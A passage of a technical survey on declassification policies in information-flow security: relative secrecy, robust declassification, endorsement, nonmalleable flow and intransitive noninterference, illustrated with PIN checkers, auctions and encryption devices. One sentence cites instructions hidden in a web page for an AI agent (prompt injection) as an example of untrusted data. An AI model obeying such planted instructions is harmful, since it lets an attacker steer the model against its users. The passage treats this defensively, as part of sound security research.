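The theorem shows that no program can do fundamentally better. If a deterministic program passes the type check and always copies the secret into a low variable, then no polynomial in *k*, such as *k*² or *k*¹⁰, bounds the number of tests it makes, where *k* is the length of the secret in bits. This is because there are 2ᵏ possible secrets, and each failed test eliminates only one. If the program stops while two candidates remain untested, its tests have had the same results for both, so it must end with the same output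 for both and be wrong about at least one.

*Secure Introduction of One-way Functions* (Volpano, 2000) restates a version of the result in terms of probability. If the secret is a random *k*-digit binary number, the chance that a polynomial-time program leaks it through `match` goes to zero as *k* grows. Counting the outcomes shows that after *q* tests, the attacker's chance is at most (*q* + 1)/2ᵏ. For a random 128-digit binary key, a trillion tests give the attacker a chance of at most about 1 in 3 × 10²⁶.

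The guarantee applies to the secret as a whole, so a program may still confirm or rule out particular values. If an attacker already knows that the secret is one of 20 values, 19 tests are enough to identify it. Sabelfeld and Sands classify relative secrecy under "when" because the secret may eventually be revealed, but only after more than polynomial time.

Volpano extends the argument to systems that publish a hash of the password. A program can misuse the hash function to extract the password one bit at a time. It sets one bit to 1 in a copy of the password and compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the original. If they match, the bit was almost certainly 1 already. Repeating this for each bit recovers a 128-bit password in 128 comparisons. Volpano's rules therefore treat the hash as low only when the program applies the function to the unaltered password. If a program passes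 this check, any limit on the chance of recovering the password from its hash in polynomial time also applies to recovering it through the program. Delimited release doesn't consider how much computation it takes to recover a secret, so a policy that releases a hash can also permit the release of the password.

### Short and predictable secrets

Relative secrecy assumes that the secret can be made longer. For any fixed length, the brute-force loop finishes within a fixed number of steps, so the theorem gives no protection to a secret of one particular size. A four-digit PIN is therefore an odd example, because neither the bank nor the customer can lengthen it to keep up with faster computers. Cash machines protect PINs by limiting the number of attempts, and that limit is not part of the theorem.

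The probability version also assumes that the secret is random, but Fredrikson points out that people choose passwords that are much easier to guess than their length suggests. His version of the theorem assumes nothing about how people choose, but it guarantees only that some secret will take a long time to find. A program that tries the thousand most popular passwords first could find most customers' passwords within a second without contradicting the theorem. Concurrency weakens the result further. Volpano and Smith found that when several threads run in step, programs that pass their check can leak a secret in time proportional to its length.

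In *All Secrets Great and Small*, Demange and Sands respond by sorting secrets by size. They start from a different slow leak, a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on until it has printed the secret, then loops forever without printing anything more. Common analysis tools accepted such programs because they ignored whether a program terminates. Leaking *n* bits this way takes about 2ⁿ outputs, which is impractical for a long random encryption key but easy for the security code on a payment card, and a single output may be enough to reveal whether a patient has HIV.

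Their type system therefore labels secret data as either "big" or "small" and allows slow leaks of big secrets but not of small ones. Data may move from a big variable to a small one but not the other way, because a program could then leak a small secret by first copying it into a big variable. The programmer has to assign the labels correctly. A long password that is easy to guess, for example, would belong with the small secrets.

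### Enforcing a budget

If a policy sets a limit in bits, a tool can check a deterministic program with a random secret just by counting the possible outputs. Smith found this encouraging in 2009 but left open whether static analysis, which had made progress with Shannon entropy, could handle min-entropy. Loops make the counting difficult. One pass through the brute-force loop contains a single test with two outcomes, but the number of outcomes for the whole loop depends on how many times it runs. If the number of passes depends on user input, the tool has to assume the worst case or find a limit on the passes elsewhere in the program.

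Unknown priors, meaning the probabilities of the different secrets before any release, cause a different problem. A program with *n* possible outputs can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most *n*, so counting outputs gives a safe limit on the min-entropy leak whatever the priors are. But without the priors, this limit doesn't show how likely the attacker is to succeed. Suppose 10% of customers choose 1234 as their PIN and 5% choose 1111, the next most popular. An attacker who tests 1234 and, if it fails, guesses 1111 succeeds 15% of the time. Without the test the chance was 10%, so the leak is 0.6 bits. A random PIN leaks a full bit to the same test, so a budget in bits would count it as the larger release, even though the attacker then succeeds only twice in 10,000.

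These calculations also assume that the attacker knows the true probabilities. Other researchers have modelled attackers whose beliefs may be wrong, and *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, by Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, combines that approach with vulnerability. The data's owner would still need to estimate what the attacker believes.

Repeated runs are harder still, because an analysis of the program text usually covers only one run. A checker that allows three guesses per run leaks at most 2 bits each time, but an attacker who can restart it will eventually learn the PIN, so the system has to keep a record that survives restarts. In *Auditing Information Leakage for Distance Metrics*, Chen and Evans audit a series of queries, each answered with a distance between the query and the secret, such as the number of positions in which two strings differ. Their method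 estimates a lower limit on the entropy that remains after all the answers so far. A separate technique is needed to ensure that no individual binary digit leaks, because plenty of entropy may remain even when one sensitive digit is public.

An auditor also has to know how the answers overlap. The shop in the earlier example logs four digits of a card number with each purchase, which amount to 13.3 bits if the digits are random. If it always logs the last four, a hundred purchases reveal no more than the first, but if the attacker chooses the positions, four purchases are enough to reveal all sixteen digits.

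## How can a policy keep an attacker from steering a release?

The shop's limit on digits fails if the attacker chooses which digits to log, so a policy has to cover who controls a release as well as what the system releases. The simplest rule lets only the owner of some data release it, but an attacker could still influence a release the owner carries out.

### Owners and readers

Myers and Liskov's decentralised label model gives every restriction on data an owner. It uses the word "principal" for any person, process or group with an interest in security. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, write a principal's policy on who may read some data as

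*o* → *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ.

Here *o* is the owner of the policy, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the other principals whom the owner allows to read the data. A principal can authorise another to act for it. For example, a manager who acts for a department may read whatever the department may read.

Several principals may have policies on the same data. Suppose a medical record carries these two:

`patient → doctor, insurer`
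`hospital → doctor, patient`

A system that enforces both policies lets only the doctor and the patient read the record. The insurer cannot read it because the hospital has not permitted it. The patient cannot change that, because only the hospital, or a principal that acts for it, may relax the hospital's policy. In this model, declassifying data means relaxing a policy on it, so a program needs the authority of the policy's owner to declassify data.

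This stops outsiders from declassifying data themselves, but outsiders may still supply the inputs to the owner's program. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe a service that must keep new data secret until an embargo ends. In slightly shortened form, its code is:

`if request_time ≥ embargo_time then out := declassify(new) else out := old`

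The service owns the data and its own code releases it, which satisfies the ownership rule. But if the requester supplies `request_time`, they can enter a date after the embargo and get the new data early.

### Trusted and untrusted data

Integrity labels describe this kind of influence. Data and code are trusted if the attacker cannot influence them, and untrusted if the attacker can. Anything a stranger types into a web form is untrusted, as are the instructions that an attacker hides in a page for an AI agent to read (prompt injection). Combined with high and low, these labels give four kinds of data:

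| | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The attacker can read it but not change it | The attacker can read it and change it |
| High | The attacker can neither read it nor change it | The attacker can change it but not read it |

Someone can change data without being able to read it, just as a person can drop a letter into a locked box without seeing what is inside.

The four kinds form the four-point lattice, which orders labels by how tightly they restrict the use of data. Information may flow from low to high and from trusted to untrusted, but not back, so low, trusted data may go anywhere and high, untrusted data must stay high and untrusted. Declassification is an exception to the secrecy rule, and endorsement is an exception to the integrity rule that treats untrusted data as trusted.

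### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001. It requires that an attacker not be able to affect what a system releases, or whether it releases anything. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, defines this property for programs and gives a check that a compiler can carry out.

The definition represents the trusted part of a program as code with gaps, *C*[•], which the attacker fills with code. *C*[*a*] is the program with the attack *a* in its gaps. An attack may read and change only low, untrusted variables, and it may not contain `declassify`. If it could, the definition would be pointless, because an attacker who can declassify secrets directly doesn't need to influence anyone else's release.

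Write *s* ~ₐ *t* if *C*[*a*] assigns the same sequence of values to low variables whether it starts in state *s* or in state *t*, where *s* and *t* are low-equivalent. In other words, an attacker who uses *a* cannot tell the two states apart. Then:

*C*[•] is robust if, for all states *s* and *t* and all attacks *a* and *a*′, *s* ~ₐ *t* implies *s* ~ₐ′ *t*.

In a robust program, if an attacker cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. A passive attacker, who leaves the untrusted code unchanged, therefore learns as much as an active one. An analysis of what the program releases can then cover only the passive attacker instead of every possible attack.

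An incompetent attacker might insert an endless loop before the release and so learn less than someone who merely watched. To rule out such cases, the full definition requires *C*[*a*] to finish from both states before any conclusion about *a*′ follows. It also excludes anything the attacker could learn from a program's failure to finish under *a*′.

Myers and colleagues illustrate robustness with a program that releases a secret `z` if `x` is true:

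`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Suppose first that the attacker controls `x`. Let `y` start at 0, and compare a state in which `z` is 3 with one in which `z` is 8:

| Attack | Final `y` if `z` = 3 | Final `y` if `z` = 8 | Can the attacker tell the states apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x := 0` | 0 | 0 | No |
| `x := 1` | 3 | 8 | Yes |

The program is not robust, because the attacker decides whether it releases `z`. If `x` is trusted, no attack can change it, so the program releases `z` either under every attack or under none.

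Now suppose that `x` is trusted and true, but the attacker can influence `z`. For example, earlier code might choose which secret to copy into `z` according to an untrusted variable `u`:

```
if u = 1 then z := salary else z := diagnosis;
y := declassify(z)
```

The program always releases a value, but the attacker chooses which one by setting `u`. If two states have the same salary and different diagnoses, the attack `u := 1` publishes the salary, which doesn't distinguish them, while `u := 0` publishes the diagnosis and lets the attacker tell them apart.

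A compiler can reject both programs by checking each `declassify` statement. For every point in the program, it keeps a program-counter label, *pc*, which records what may have influenced whether execution reaches that point. Inside a branch that tests an untrusted variable, for instance, *pc* is untrusted. Let ℓ′ be the label of the expression *e* before the release and ℓ its label afterwards. The compiler accepts `v := declassify(e)` if:

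*pc* and ℓ′ are both trusted, ℓ and ℓ′ have the same integrity, and ℓ ⊔ *pc* ⊑ label(`v`).

The symbol ⊔ combines the restrictions of two labels, and ⊑ means "is no more restricted than". The last condition therefore ensures that `v` is allowed to hold the released value and doesn't reveal anything else through the branch where the assignment occurs.

When `x` is untrusted, *pc* is untrusted at the release, so the compiler rejects the program. When `u` determines which secret goes into `z`, the value of `z` is untrusted, and the compiler rejects that program too. Zdancewic's earlier rules checked only *pc*, and Myers and colleagues give a program of the second type that those rules wrongly accept.

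The compiler also forbids gaps inside branches that depend on a secret, because attacker code placed there could reveal which branch was running. Myers and colleagues prove that every program passing these checks is robust.

### Why a password checker needs endorsement

The PIN checker fails the definition. Its guess comes from the person at the keypad, who may be the attacker:

`ok := declassify(guess = pin)`

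If the PIN is 1234 in one state and 7070 in another, a guess of 5555 fails in both and doesn't distinguish them, but a guess of 1234 succeeds only in the first. The attacker's choice of guess therefore affects what the program releases, which robustness forbids. A PIN checker that met the definition would have to ignore what the customer types.

Selling information causes the same problem. Suppose a customer pays for one of two secret files, and the seller doesn't mind which. The customer, who is outside the system, decides which file is released, so the program isn't robust even though it does what the seller wants.

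The programmer can mark this influence as acceptable with an endorsement:

```
g := endorse(guess);
ok := declassify(g = pin)
```

The `endorse` annotation leaves the value unchanged but makes it trusted from then on. For the PIN checker, this means the bank accepts any guess as the basis for a release. The compiler's check on `declassify` then succeeds because `g` and `pin` are both trusted.

Qualified robustness is the corresponding guarantee. It is defined like robustness, except that it treats `endorse` as if it could return any value and compares the sets of observations that could result. In the PIN checker, the set for the PIN 1234 includes a successful guess of 1234, while the set for 7070 doesn't. This difference exists under every attack, since any guess is possible under each one. No attack can therefore distinguish two PINs that another attack can't. An attacker may still influence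 releases through endorsed values, but should have no other influence over them.

The decision to endorse must itself be trusted, and attacker code may not endorse anything. Myers and colleagues show why with a program like this one, in which the attacker controls `x`:

```
if x then y := endorse(z);
if y then v := declassify(w)
```

Suppose `y` starts as false and `z` is true. The attacker decides, by setting `x`, whether `y` becomes true and so whether the program releases `w`. The endorsement covers the value of `z` but not the choice to use it. The compiler rejects the program because the endorsement occurs in a branch that depends on `x`.

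The game of Battleship needs both annotations. Each player hides ships on a grid, and the players take turns firing at a square on the other's grid and learning whether they hit anything. A player's program has to let the opponent choose a square and then reveal whether the shot hit, so it endorses the opponent's move and declassifies the reply. The opponent can choose any square but cannot make the program reveal two squares in one turn.

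Qualified robustness accepts some insecure programs in which one apparent leak masks another, but the compiler's rules reject the examples that Myers and colleagues give.

### Replacing the password with another secret

Endorsing the guess does not make it safe for an attacker to change the stored PIN. Lecture notes by Meyers (2019), in *Secure Typed Languages*, describe an attacker who overwrites a stored password with some other secret and then tests guesses against it. Suppose a bank's system also stores the code for its alarm, and an attacker can make the system run

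`pin := alarm_code`

before the PIN check. The attacker cannot read either variable. But each guess at the PIN now tests a guess at the alarm code, so the attacker can find the code by brute force. The check still declassifies only `g = pin`, as the programmer intended. This is another case of laundering.

The rule for `declassify` prevents the attack by requiring the whole expression to be trusted. If an attacker can influence `pin`, the comparison is untrusted, and the compiler rejects the release even if the program has endorsed the guess.

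Myers and colleagues consider a related attack on a system that stores password hashes. One routine hashes a password and declassifies the result, and another compares a password with a stored hash. An attacker can learn whether a secret `x` equals some value `y` by passing `x` to the hashing routine as though it were a password, and then passing `y` to the comparison routine. If `x` is 2 in one state and 3 in another, choosing 0 for `y` does not distinguish the two states, but choosing 2 does. The compiler rejects the program because `y` is untrusted. A policy that only requires releases to go through approved routines would accept it.

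The same danger arises when users change their passwords. If the new password can come from anywhere, an attacker might install another secret as the password and test guesses against it. The strict rule requires both the old and the new password to be trusted. Myers and colleagues also give a version that endorses both passwords. It assumes that checking the old one gives enough assurance about the person making the change, an assumption the type system cannot verify.

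### Parties who do not trust each other

So far we have assumed one attacker with fixed powers, but in many systems each party regards the others as possible attackers. Chong and Myers use a series of ten sealed-bid auctions as an example. In each auction, Alice and Bob submit secret bids, and the auctioneer's program declassifies both bids and works out the winner.

Alice worries that Bob might make the program publish her bid before he submits his own, so that he could win as cheaply as possible. She also worries that he might change what the program publishes, so that it reveals her credit card number or her bid for the next auction. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may worry about the auctioneer.

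To cover all these cases, Chong and Myers extend the decentralised label model so that a principal can state who may have influenced some data as well as who may read it. Each principal then has its own view of what every other principal can read and influence. A program is robust against all attackers if, for every pair of principals *p* and *q*, it is robust against *q* with the powers that *p* believes *q* has.

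Checking the definition for every pair separately would be impractical. A compiler may not even know all the principals, or who will act for whom when the program runs. Chong and Myers therefore give a condition that it can check from the labels alone. For each principal *p*, let readers(*p*, before) and readers(*p*, after) be the principals who, in *p*'s view, may read the data before and after the release. Let writers(*p*) be those who may have influenced the data. The condition is:

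readers(*p*, after) ∩ writers(*p*) ⊆ readers(*p*, before).

Anyone who can both influence the data and read the released result must already have been allowed to read the data. The same rule applies to anyone who may have influenced the decision to release and can read the result.

In the auction, only Alice and the auctioneer may read Alice's bid before the release, and everyone may read it afterwards. In Alice's view, only she and the auctioneer may have influenced the bid or the time of its release. Both could already read the bid, so the condition holds. If the program let Bob decide when the auction ends, he could influence a release that gives him access to a bid he could not read before, so the compiler would reject the program.

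Alice still has to trust the auctioneer, who decides when each auction begins. Bob has to accept that Alice chooses her own bid. The program endorses her bid for this purpose when it collects the bids, because the auction's security doesn't depend on the amount. Chong and Myers implemented these rules in Jif.

### What the attacker controls at each step

Askarov and Myers found that the earlier definitions of robustness apply only to runs that finish, so any program that never finishes satisfies them, whatever it releases while running. Servers normally run without stopping, so the definitions give no assurance about many of the programs most exposed to attackers.

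Their alternative follows a program step by step and records what the attacker knows, meaning the set of secret inputs that are still possible given what the attacker has seen. Consider a program in which the attacker chooses `u`:

`l := (u > h)`

If `h` is 7 and cannot be negative, three attacks have these results:

| Attack | Published answer | What the attacker then knows |
|---|---|---|
| `u := 0` | No | `h` is at least 0 |
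| `u := 5` | No | `h` is at least 5 |
| `u := 10` | Yes | `h` is less than 10 |

The published answer is the same whether the attacker sets `u` to 0 or to 5, but the attacker learns something in only one of these attacks. Comparing outputs alone would not reveal this difference.

Askarov and Myers describe attacker control as a set of attacks that have affected the attacker's knowledge in the same way. A large set means that the attacker has little influence, because most choices make no difference. To test robustness, they look at each step that gives the attacker new knowledge. Just before that step, they collect the attacks that have had the same effect so far and will go on either to release something or to finish. The program is robust if all of them lead to the same release:

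attacks that could release something next ⊆ attacks that give this release.

The program `l := (u < h)` fails. If `h` is 7 and the attacker sets `u` to 5, the program publishes yes. If the attacker sets `u` to 9 instead, the program also releases an answer, but the answer is no, so that attack belongs to the set on the left but not to the set on the right.

This test can reject programs that the definition of Myers and colleagues accepts. Consider:

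`l1 := (u < h); l2 := h`

By the end, an observer knows `h` exactly under every attack, so the attacks are equivalent under the definition that compares complete runs, and the program is accepted. The step-by-step test rejects the program because the attacker chooses what it reveals about `h` before it publishes the whole value. This disagreement between the tests matters if the program can stop between the two assignments.

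An attacker who only prevents a release does not violate the condition. In `while u > 0 do skip; l := h`, a positive `u` makes the program loop forever, so it never publishes `h`. Askarov and Myers treat this as an attack on availability. But in `while u > h do skip; l := 1`, whether the loop finishes reveals whether `u` is greater than `h`. The program fails one version of their definition, which covers this leak. A more permissive version does not cover it.

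They also handle endorsement without pretending that it returns arbitrary values. When they compare attacks, they leave out those that differ only because the program endorsed a different value. What the programmer endorses therefore matters:

```
l1 := endorse(u);
l2 := (u < h)
```

This program passes. The endorsement covers `u` itself, so the attacks still being compared all use the same `u` and get the same answer about `h`. If the first line were instead `l1 := endorse(u < k)`, where `k` is another secret, the program would fail. The endorsement would then cover only the comparison with `k`, and two values of `u` may give the same answer about `k` but different answers about `h`.

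This approach could also repair the embargo service. The program can check the requested time and endorse it only if it is in the past. Requesters can then choose the time, but not one that would get around the embargo.

### Why endorsement needs limits too

Endorsement weakens the guarantee wherever a program uses it. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), older definitions of robust declassification forbade endorsement altogether. Its own definition permits some endorsements, but an attacker who may influence a secret input can still affect how much information a program reveals. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives three programs that show the danger, all of which earlier type systems accept.

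A password checker might label the guess as untrusted, and also as secret because it may be a real password. The checker endorses the guess, compares it with the stored password, and declassifies the answer. Because the label allows the guess to be secret, faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can pass the stored password itself as the guess. The comparison then succeeds, and someone who doesn't know the password can log in, even though nobody has read a secret improperly. The mistake was to endorse a value as the user's own guess when the user could not have known it.

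A sealed-bid auction can fail in the same way. Suppose that Alice's bid goes to both parties in sealed form, under a label that prevents Bob from reading it unless Alice agrees. The label still allows Bob's code to compute with the bid, so he can submit

`b_bid := a_bid + 1`.

Bob's bid is always one more than Alice's, so if she bids 100, his bid is 101. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and opens both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without having seen Alice's bid beforehand. The name "nonmalleable information flow" comes from an analogy with cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn the ciphertext of one value into the ciphertext of a related value.

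In the remaining example, which Cecchetti and colleagues take from Wittbold and Johnson, a program picks a random bit *x* and shows it to a user with access to secrets. The user sends back a bit *y*, and the program publishes *x* ⊕ *y*, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The random bit is meant to conceal *y*. But the user can choose *y* = *z* ⊕ *x*, where *z* is another secret bit. The program then publishes *x* ⊕ *z* ⊕ *x*, which is *z*.

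All three programs endorse untrusted data that may depend on secrets. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore require endorsement to be transparent, meaning that a program may endorse data only if those who supplied it could have read it. In the password checker, the guess must be labelled as readable by the person who makes it. That person may not read the stored password, so no code can pass it as a guess. In the auction, each bid should be labelled as readable only by its bidder, so Bob can no longer submit a bid computed from Alice's.

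The formal definition mirrors the one for robust declassification. Both compare four runs of a program, with two secrets and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 | Run 11 | Run 12 |
| Secret 2 | Run 21 | Run 22 |

Robust declassification requires that if runs 11 and 21 agree in their low data, so do runs 12 and 22. Transparent endorsement requires that the attacker's ability to affect trusted data not depend on the secret, so if runs 11 and 12 agree in their trusted data, runs 21 and 22 must too.

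The auction violates this condition. Suppose attack 1 always bids 101 and attack 2 bids one more than Alice. If Alice bids 100, both attacks give an endorsed bid of 101. If she bids 200, attack 1 gives 101 and attack 2 gives 201. Whether the attacks give different results therefore depends on Alice's bid, which Bob cannot read.

Noninterference can be checked by comparing two runs of a program, but checking whether an attacker influences a release requires repeating the comparison under another attack. Cecchetti and colleagues exclude pairs of inputs that make a comparison meaningless. For example, if a program uses a secret to choose between two values supplied by an attacker, the attacker learns nothing when the values are identical.

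The policy needs a further adjustment for programs that both declassify and endorse, because an endorsed value is allowed to influence later releases. Nonmalleable information flow combines the two conditions and checks them at each release or endorsement. It compares attacks only if they have led the program to endorse the same values up to that point, and it compares secrets only if the program has released the same values up to that point. For example, two attacks that lead to the same endorsed guess must affect the next release in the same way.

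A type system enforces nonmalleable information flow by letting a program declassify data only if the data are trusted enough, and endorse data only if they are public enough. Data that are both secret and untrusted from an attacker's point of view meet neither requirement, so they cannot affect anything public or trusted. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program that passes their rules has nonmalleable information flow, and they implemented the rules in Haskell. Their rules treat declassification and endorsement symmetrically, whereas Myers and colleagues had earlier treated them differently and called the relation between them unsettled.

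*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) extends the approach to what an attacker can learn from whether a program continues or gets stuck. The extended type system allows some of these leaks but prevents attackers from controlling them. A proof assistant has checked all the theorems.

### Leaks that the attacker does not influence

All these definitions restrict the attacker's influence and leave open how much a program releases. The program `l := declassify(h)` publishes the entire secret, and it is robust if `h` is trusted, because every attack leads to the same release. Askarov and Myers give a less obvious case:

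`l1 := h; l2 := (u < h)`

Their definition accepts the program. The attacker chooses `u`, but the program has already published `h`, so the attacker learns nothing new from the comparison.

Robustness and delimited release therefore catch different mistakes. The salary program that overwrites two salaries before publishing the "average" violates delimited release, yet it is robust if all of its code and data are trusted. A program that releases one of two secrets satisfies delimited release if its policy lists both as escape hatches, but it is not robust if an attacker chooses which secret is released. Myers and colleagues describe robustness as only one part of a secure release. They expect it to help in checking policies that state what a program may release, since such policies can have subtle weaknesses when an attacker is present.

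## How can a policy fix where in a system a release happens?

A system is easier to trust if every release passes through one small part of it, because only that part needs permission to release anything. Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish two kinds of policy that require this. Policies about levels let information pass from a high level to a low one only through a party appointed to release it. Policies about code let information leave only at marked statements in a program.

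### A path through the declassifier

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Messages arrive unencrypted on the Red side and leave on the Black side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network's switches have to read it. The policy allows information to get from Red to Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

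The simplest policy of this kind has three parties: a high party H, a declassifier D and a low party L. If → means "may send information to", the policy is

H → D and D → L, but not H → L.

Ordinary security levels are transitive, meaning that if A may send information to B, and B to C, then A may also send it directly to C. The policy above is intransitive, and the matching security property is called intransitive noninterference.

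Goguen and Meseguer suggested in 1982 that their definition of noninterference could express such policies, but they later recognised that it could not. Their definition deletes the actions of every party that may not send information to L, and requires that L see no difference. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, describes a small system that fails this test. H can file a report (action *h*), and D can tell L whether H has filed one (action *d*). L sees 1 if D has acted since H first filed a report, and 0 otherwise. L therefore sees 1 after *h* and then *d*, but 0 once the definition deletes *h*, so the system fails even though D released only what it was meant to release. Rushby points out that D could meet the 1982 definition if it consisted of two isolated halves, one receiving information from H and the other sending information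 to L, but D could then never release any of H's information.

Haigh and Young (1987) changed which actions the definition deletes. An action by H now stays in the sequence if D acts after it, because D may have passed the information on. To find the actions that may affect L, one works backwards from the end of the sequence and keeps a set of parties, which at first contains only L. If the party that performed an action may send information to anyone in the set, the action stays and that party joins the set. Otherwise one deletes the action. Write ipurge(*w*, *u*) for what remains of the sequence *w* when one does this for a party *u*. The system is secure if, for every *w* and *u*,

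out(*w*, *u*) = out(ipurge(*w*, *u*), *u*).

For the sequence *h*, *d*, the last action is *d*. D may send information to L, so *d* stays and D joins the set. H may send information to D, so *h* stays too. If the order is *d*, *h*, the set contains only L when one reaches *h*, and H may not send information to L, so *h* goes. The results for L are:

| Actions in order | After the ordinary purge | After the intransitive purge | What L sees |
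|---|---|---|---|
| *h*, *d* | *d* | *h*, *d* | 1 |
| *d*, *h* | *d* | *d* | 0 |
| *h*, *d*, *h* | *d* | *h*, *d* | 1 |
| *d*, *h*, *d* | *d*, *d* | *d*, *h*, *d* | 1 |

In each row, L sees the same after the full sequence as after the intransitive purge, so the system passes. A system that showed L a 1 as soon as H filed a report would fail on the sequence *d*, *h*, because L would see 1 after the full sequence and 0 after *d* alone.

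The definition covers every possible sequence, so Rushby reduces it to conditions on single actions. The analyst first decides, for each party, which states of the system look alike to that party. For L, the conditions are:

- If two states look alike to L, any action by L produces the same output in both.
- An action by a party that may not send information to L leaves L's view unchanged.
- If two states look alike both to L and to the party that acts, they still look alike to L after the action.

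The last condition is stricter in ordinary noninterference, where it applies even when the acting party can tell the two states apart. Rushby's version lets D show L a difference that D can see, but not one that only H can see. He proves that any system meeting these conditions is secure, and a theorem prover has checked the proof.

### Learning the order of events

In 2007, van der Meyden objected that Haigh and Young's definition lets information through that no permitted message could have carried. Suppose that there are two high parties, H1 and H2, and that each has its own declassifier:

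H1 → D1 → L and H2 → D2 → L.

For example, two government departments might each have a press officer who knows only what that department has decided. Eggert and colleagues describe a system in which L learns which high party acted first once both declassifiers have acted:

| Actions in order | What D1 may know | What D2 may know | What L sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h1*, *h2*, *d1*, *d2* | H1 has acted | H2 has acted | 1 |
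| *h2*, *h1*, *d1*, *d2* | H1 has acted | H2 has acted | 2 |

The declassifiers may not know which high party acted first, and they could not work it out together because the parties share no clock. Yet the system satisfies Haigh and Young's definition. Each high action comes before an action by its own declassifier, so the intransitive purge deletes nothing from either sequence. The purge doesn't reorder actions, so the two sequences remain different, and the definition allows L to tell them apart.

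Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, states the principle that this system breaks. Whatever a party knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the parties that may affect it. His replacement definition, TA-security, therefore keeps a record of the most that each party may know. Let ta(*w*, *u*) be this record for party *u* after the actions *w*. Every record starts empty, which we write as ε. If a party *p* then performs an action *a*, the new record is

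- ta(*wa*, *u*) = ta(*w*, *u*), if *p* may not send information to *u*;
- ta(*wa*, *u*) = (ta(*w*, *u*), ta(*w*, *p*), *a*), if it may.

In the second case, *u* keeps its old record and adds to it everything *p* was permitted to know and the fact that *p* performed *a*. A system is TA-secure if each party sees the same thing after any two sequences that give it the same record.

After *h1* and *h2*, in either order, D1's record is (ε, ε, *h1*) and D2's is (ε, ε, *h2*). When D1 acts and then D2, L's record becomes

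((ε, (ε, ε, *h1*), *d1*), (ε, ε, *h2*), *d2*).

It is the same for both sequences, so L must see the same thing in both, and the system fails. If the two departments shared a single declassifier, its record would be ((ε, ε, *h1*), ε, *h2*) for one order and ((ε, ε, *h2*), ε, *h1*) for the other. The declassifier would then be permitted to know the order and could pass it to L.

TA-security limits a declassifier to releasing information it is permitted to have, even if it has not observed that information. In an example from *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012), a declassifier receives an email attachment from H and forwards it to L without opening it, and the system is still TA-secure. A stricter definition, TO-security, addresses this by using a record of what each party has actually observed and done, but it is much harder to check.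 For finite-state systems, Eggert and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that check both Haigh and Young's definition and TA-security and return a counterexample if the system fails. They prove that no algorithm can check TO-security in general.

These policies also let designers work in stages. Van der Meyden considers a design that replaces H with two users and a database, where only the database may send information to the declassifier. Any system that meets this detailed policy also meets the original one. He proves that the same is true of any such refinement, under all the definitions above, as long as the detailed policy adds no route between parties that the original kept apart.

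### Marking the place in the code

In a program, a policy can name the statements that may release information. Mantel and Sands, in *Controlled Declassification based on Intransitive Noninterference*, combine this with a policy about levels. Their policy has the usual ordering of levels and a separate list of exceptions, each of which permits a release from one level to another. A program may use an exception only in a declassifying assignment, which we write in square brackets:

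`[l := h]`

All other statements must obey the usual ordering. Even a marked assignment may reveal only the data it reads, and not the reason the program reached it. Sabelfeld and Sands give this example:

`if h = 0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]`

The policy permits the program to release `h1` or `h2`, but an observer who knows both values also learns from `l` whether `h` is zero. Mantel and Sands's condition therefore rejects the program. The programmer has to mark the release of the test as well:

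`[l0 := (h = 0)]; if l0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]`

Other researchers have drawn the line differently. Sabelfeld and Sands report that a definition by Dam accepts the program without the extra marking.

*On Declassification and the Non-Disclosure Policy* (Almeida Matos and Boudol, 2005) lets a programmer mark a region of code instead of a single assignment. In its language, `flow F in M` adds the flows listed in `F` to the policy while the program runs `M`. A programmer could, for instance, allow flows from high to low while a program prepares a bill and forbid them afterwards. The paper's security condition, non-disclosure, requires each step to obey the policy in force at that point. Almeida Matos and Boudol (2009) give a type system that enforces non-disclosure in programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time.

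### Restarting the comparison after each step

Marking a statement creates a problem for any definition that compares two runs. Consider

`[l := h1]; l := h2`

The programmer permits the release of `h1` but not `h2`. If `h1` is 3 in one run and 8 in the other, the runs have different low data after the marked assignment, as the policy allows. A definition that required the low data to match throughout both runs would reject every useful release, but one that stopped comparing the runs at the first permitted difference would fail to detect the leak of `h2`.

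Mantel and Sands, and Almeida Matos and Boudol, solve this by comparing programs one step at a time and starting afresh after each step. For a program with two levels and one thread, a simplified version of Mantel and Sands's condition is as follows. Two programs match if, for all low-equivalent states *s* and *s*′, whenever one program can take a step from *s* to a state *t*, the other can take a step of the same kind, marked or unmarked, from *s*′ to a state *t*′ such that

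- *t* ≈ *t*′, unless the step is a declassifying assignment and *s* and *s*′ differ in their high data; and
- what remains of the two programs also matches.

A program is secure if it matches itself. The second requirement means that the remaining code must pass from every pair of low-equivalent states, not only from the states that the two runs have reached. In the example, `l := h2` remains after the marked assignment. If two states have the same `l` but different values of `h2`, this unmarked step gives `l` different values, so the program fails.

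The exception for declassifying assignments is also why the choice between `h1` and `h2` fails. After the test of `h`, one run has `[l := h1]` left to execute and the other has `[l := h2]`. If both continue from the same state, with `h1` = 3 and `h2` = 8, one sets `l` to 3 and the other sets it to 8. This difference can only come from the secret test.

Because the comparison restarts, a marked release cannot hide a leak elsewhere in the program. Delimited release has this weakness, since it collects escape hatches from the whole program text, including code that never runs. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example

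`if true then l := h * h else l := declassify(h * h)`

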